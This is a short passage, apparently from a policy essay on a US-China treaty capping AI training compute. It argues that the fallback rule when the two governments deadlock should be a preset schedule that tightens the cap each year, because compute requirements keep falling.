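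The most important clause may be the default that applies when the parties can't agree. If the United States and China both had to approve every change, a deadlock would leave the cap in place while compute requirements kept falling, by 20-fold a year at Scher's median. The default could instead be a preset schedule that lowers the cap by a stated factor each year unless both governments accept evidence that a smaller reduction is enough. A deadlock would then make the cap stricter, which would give a government that wanted a higher cap a reason to share its data.
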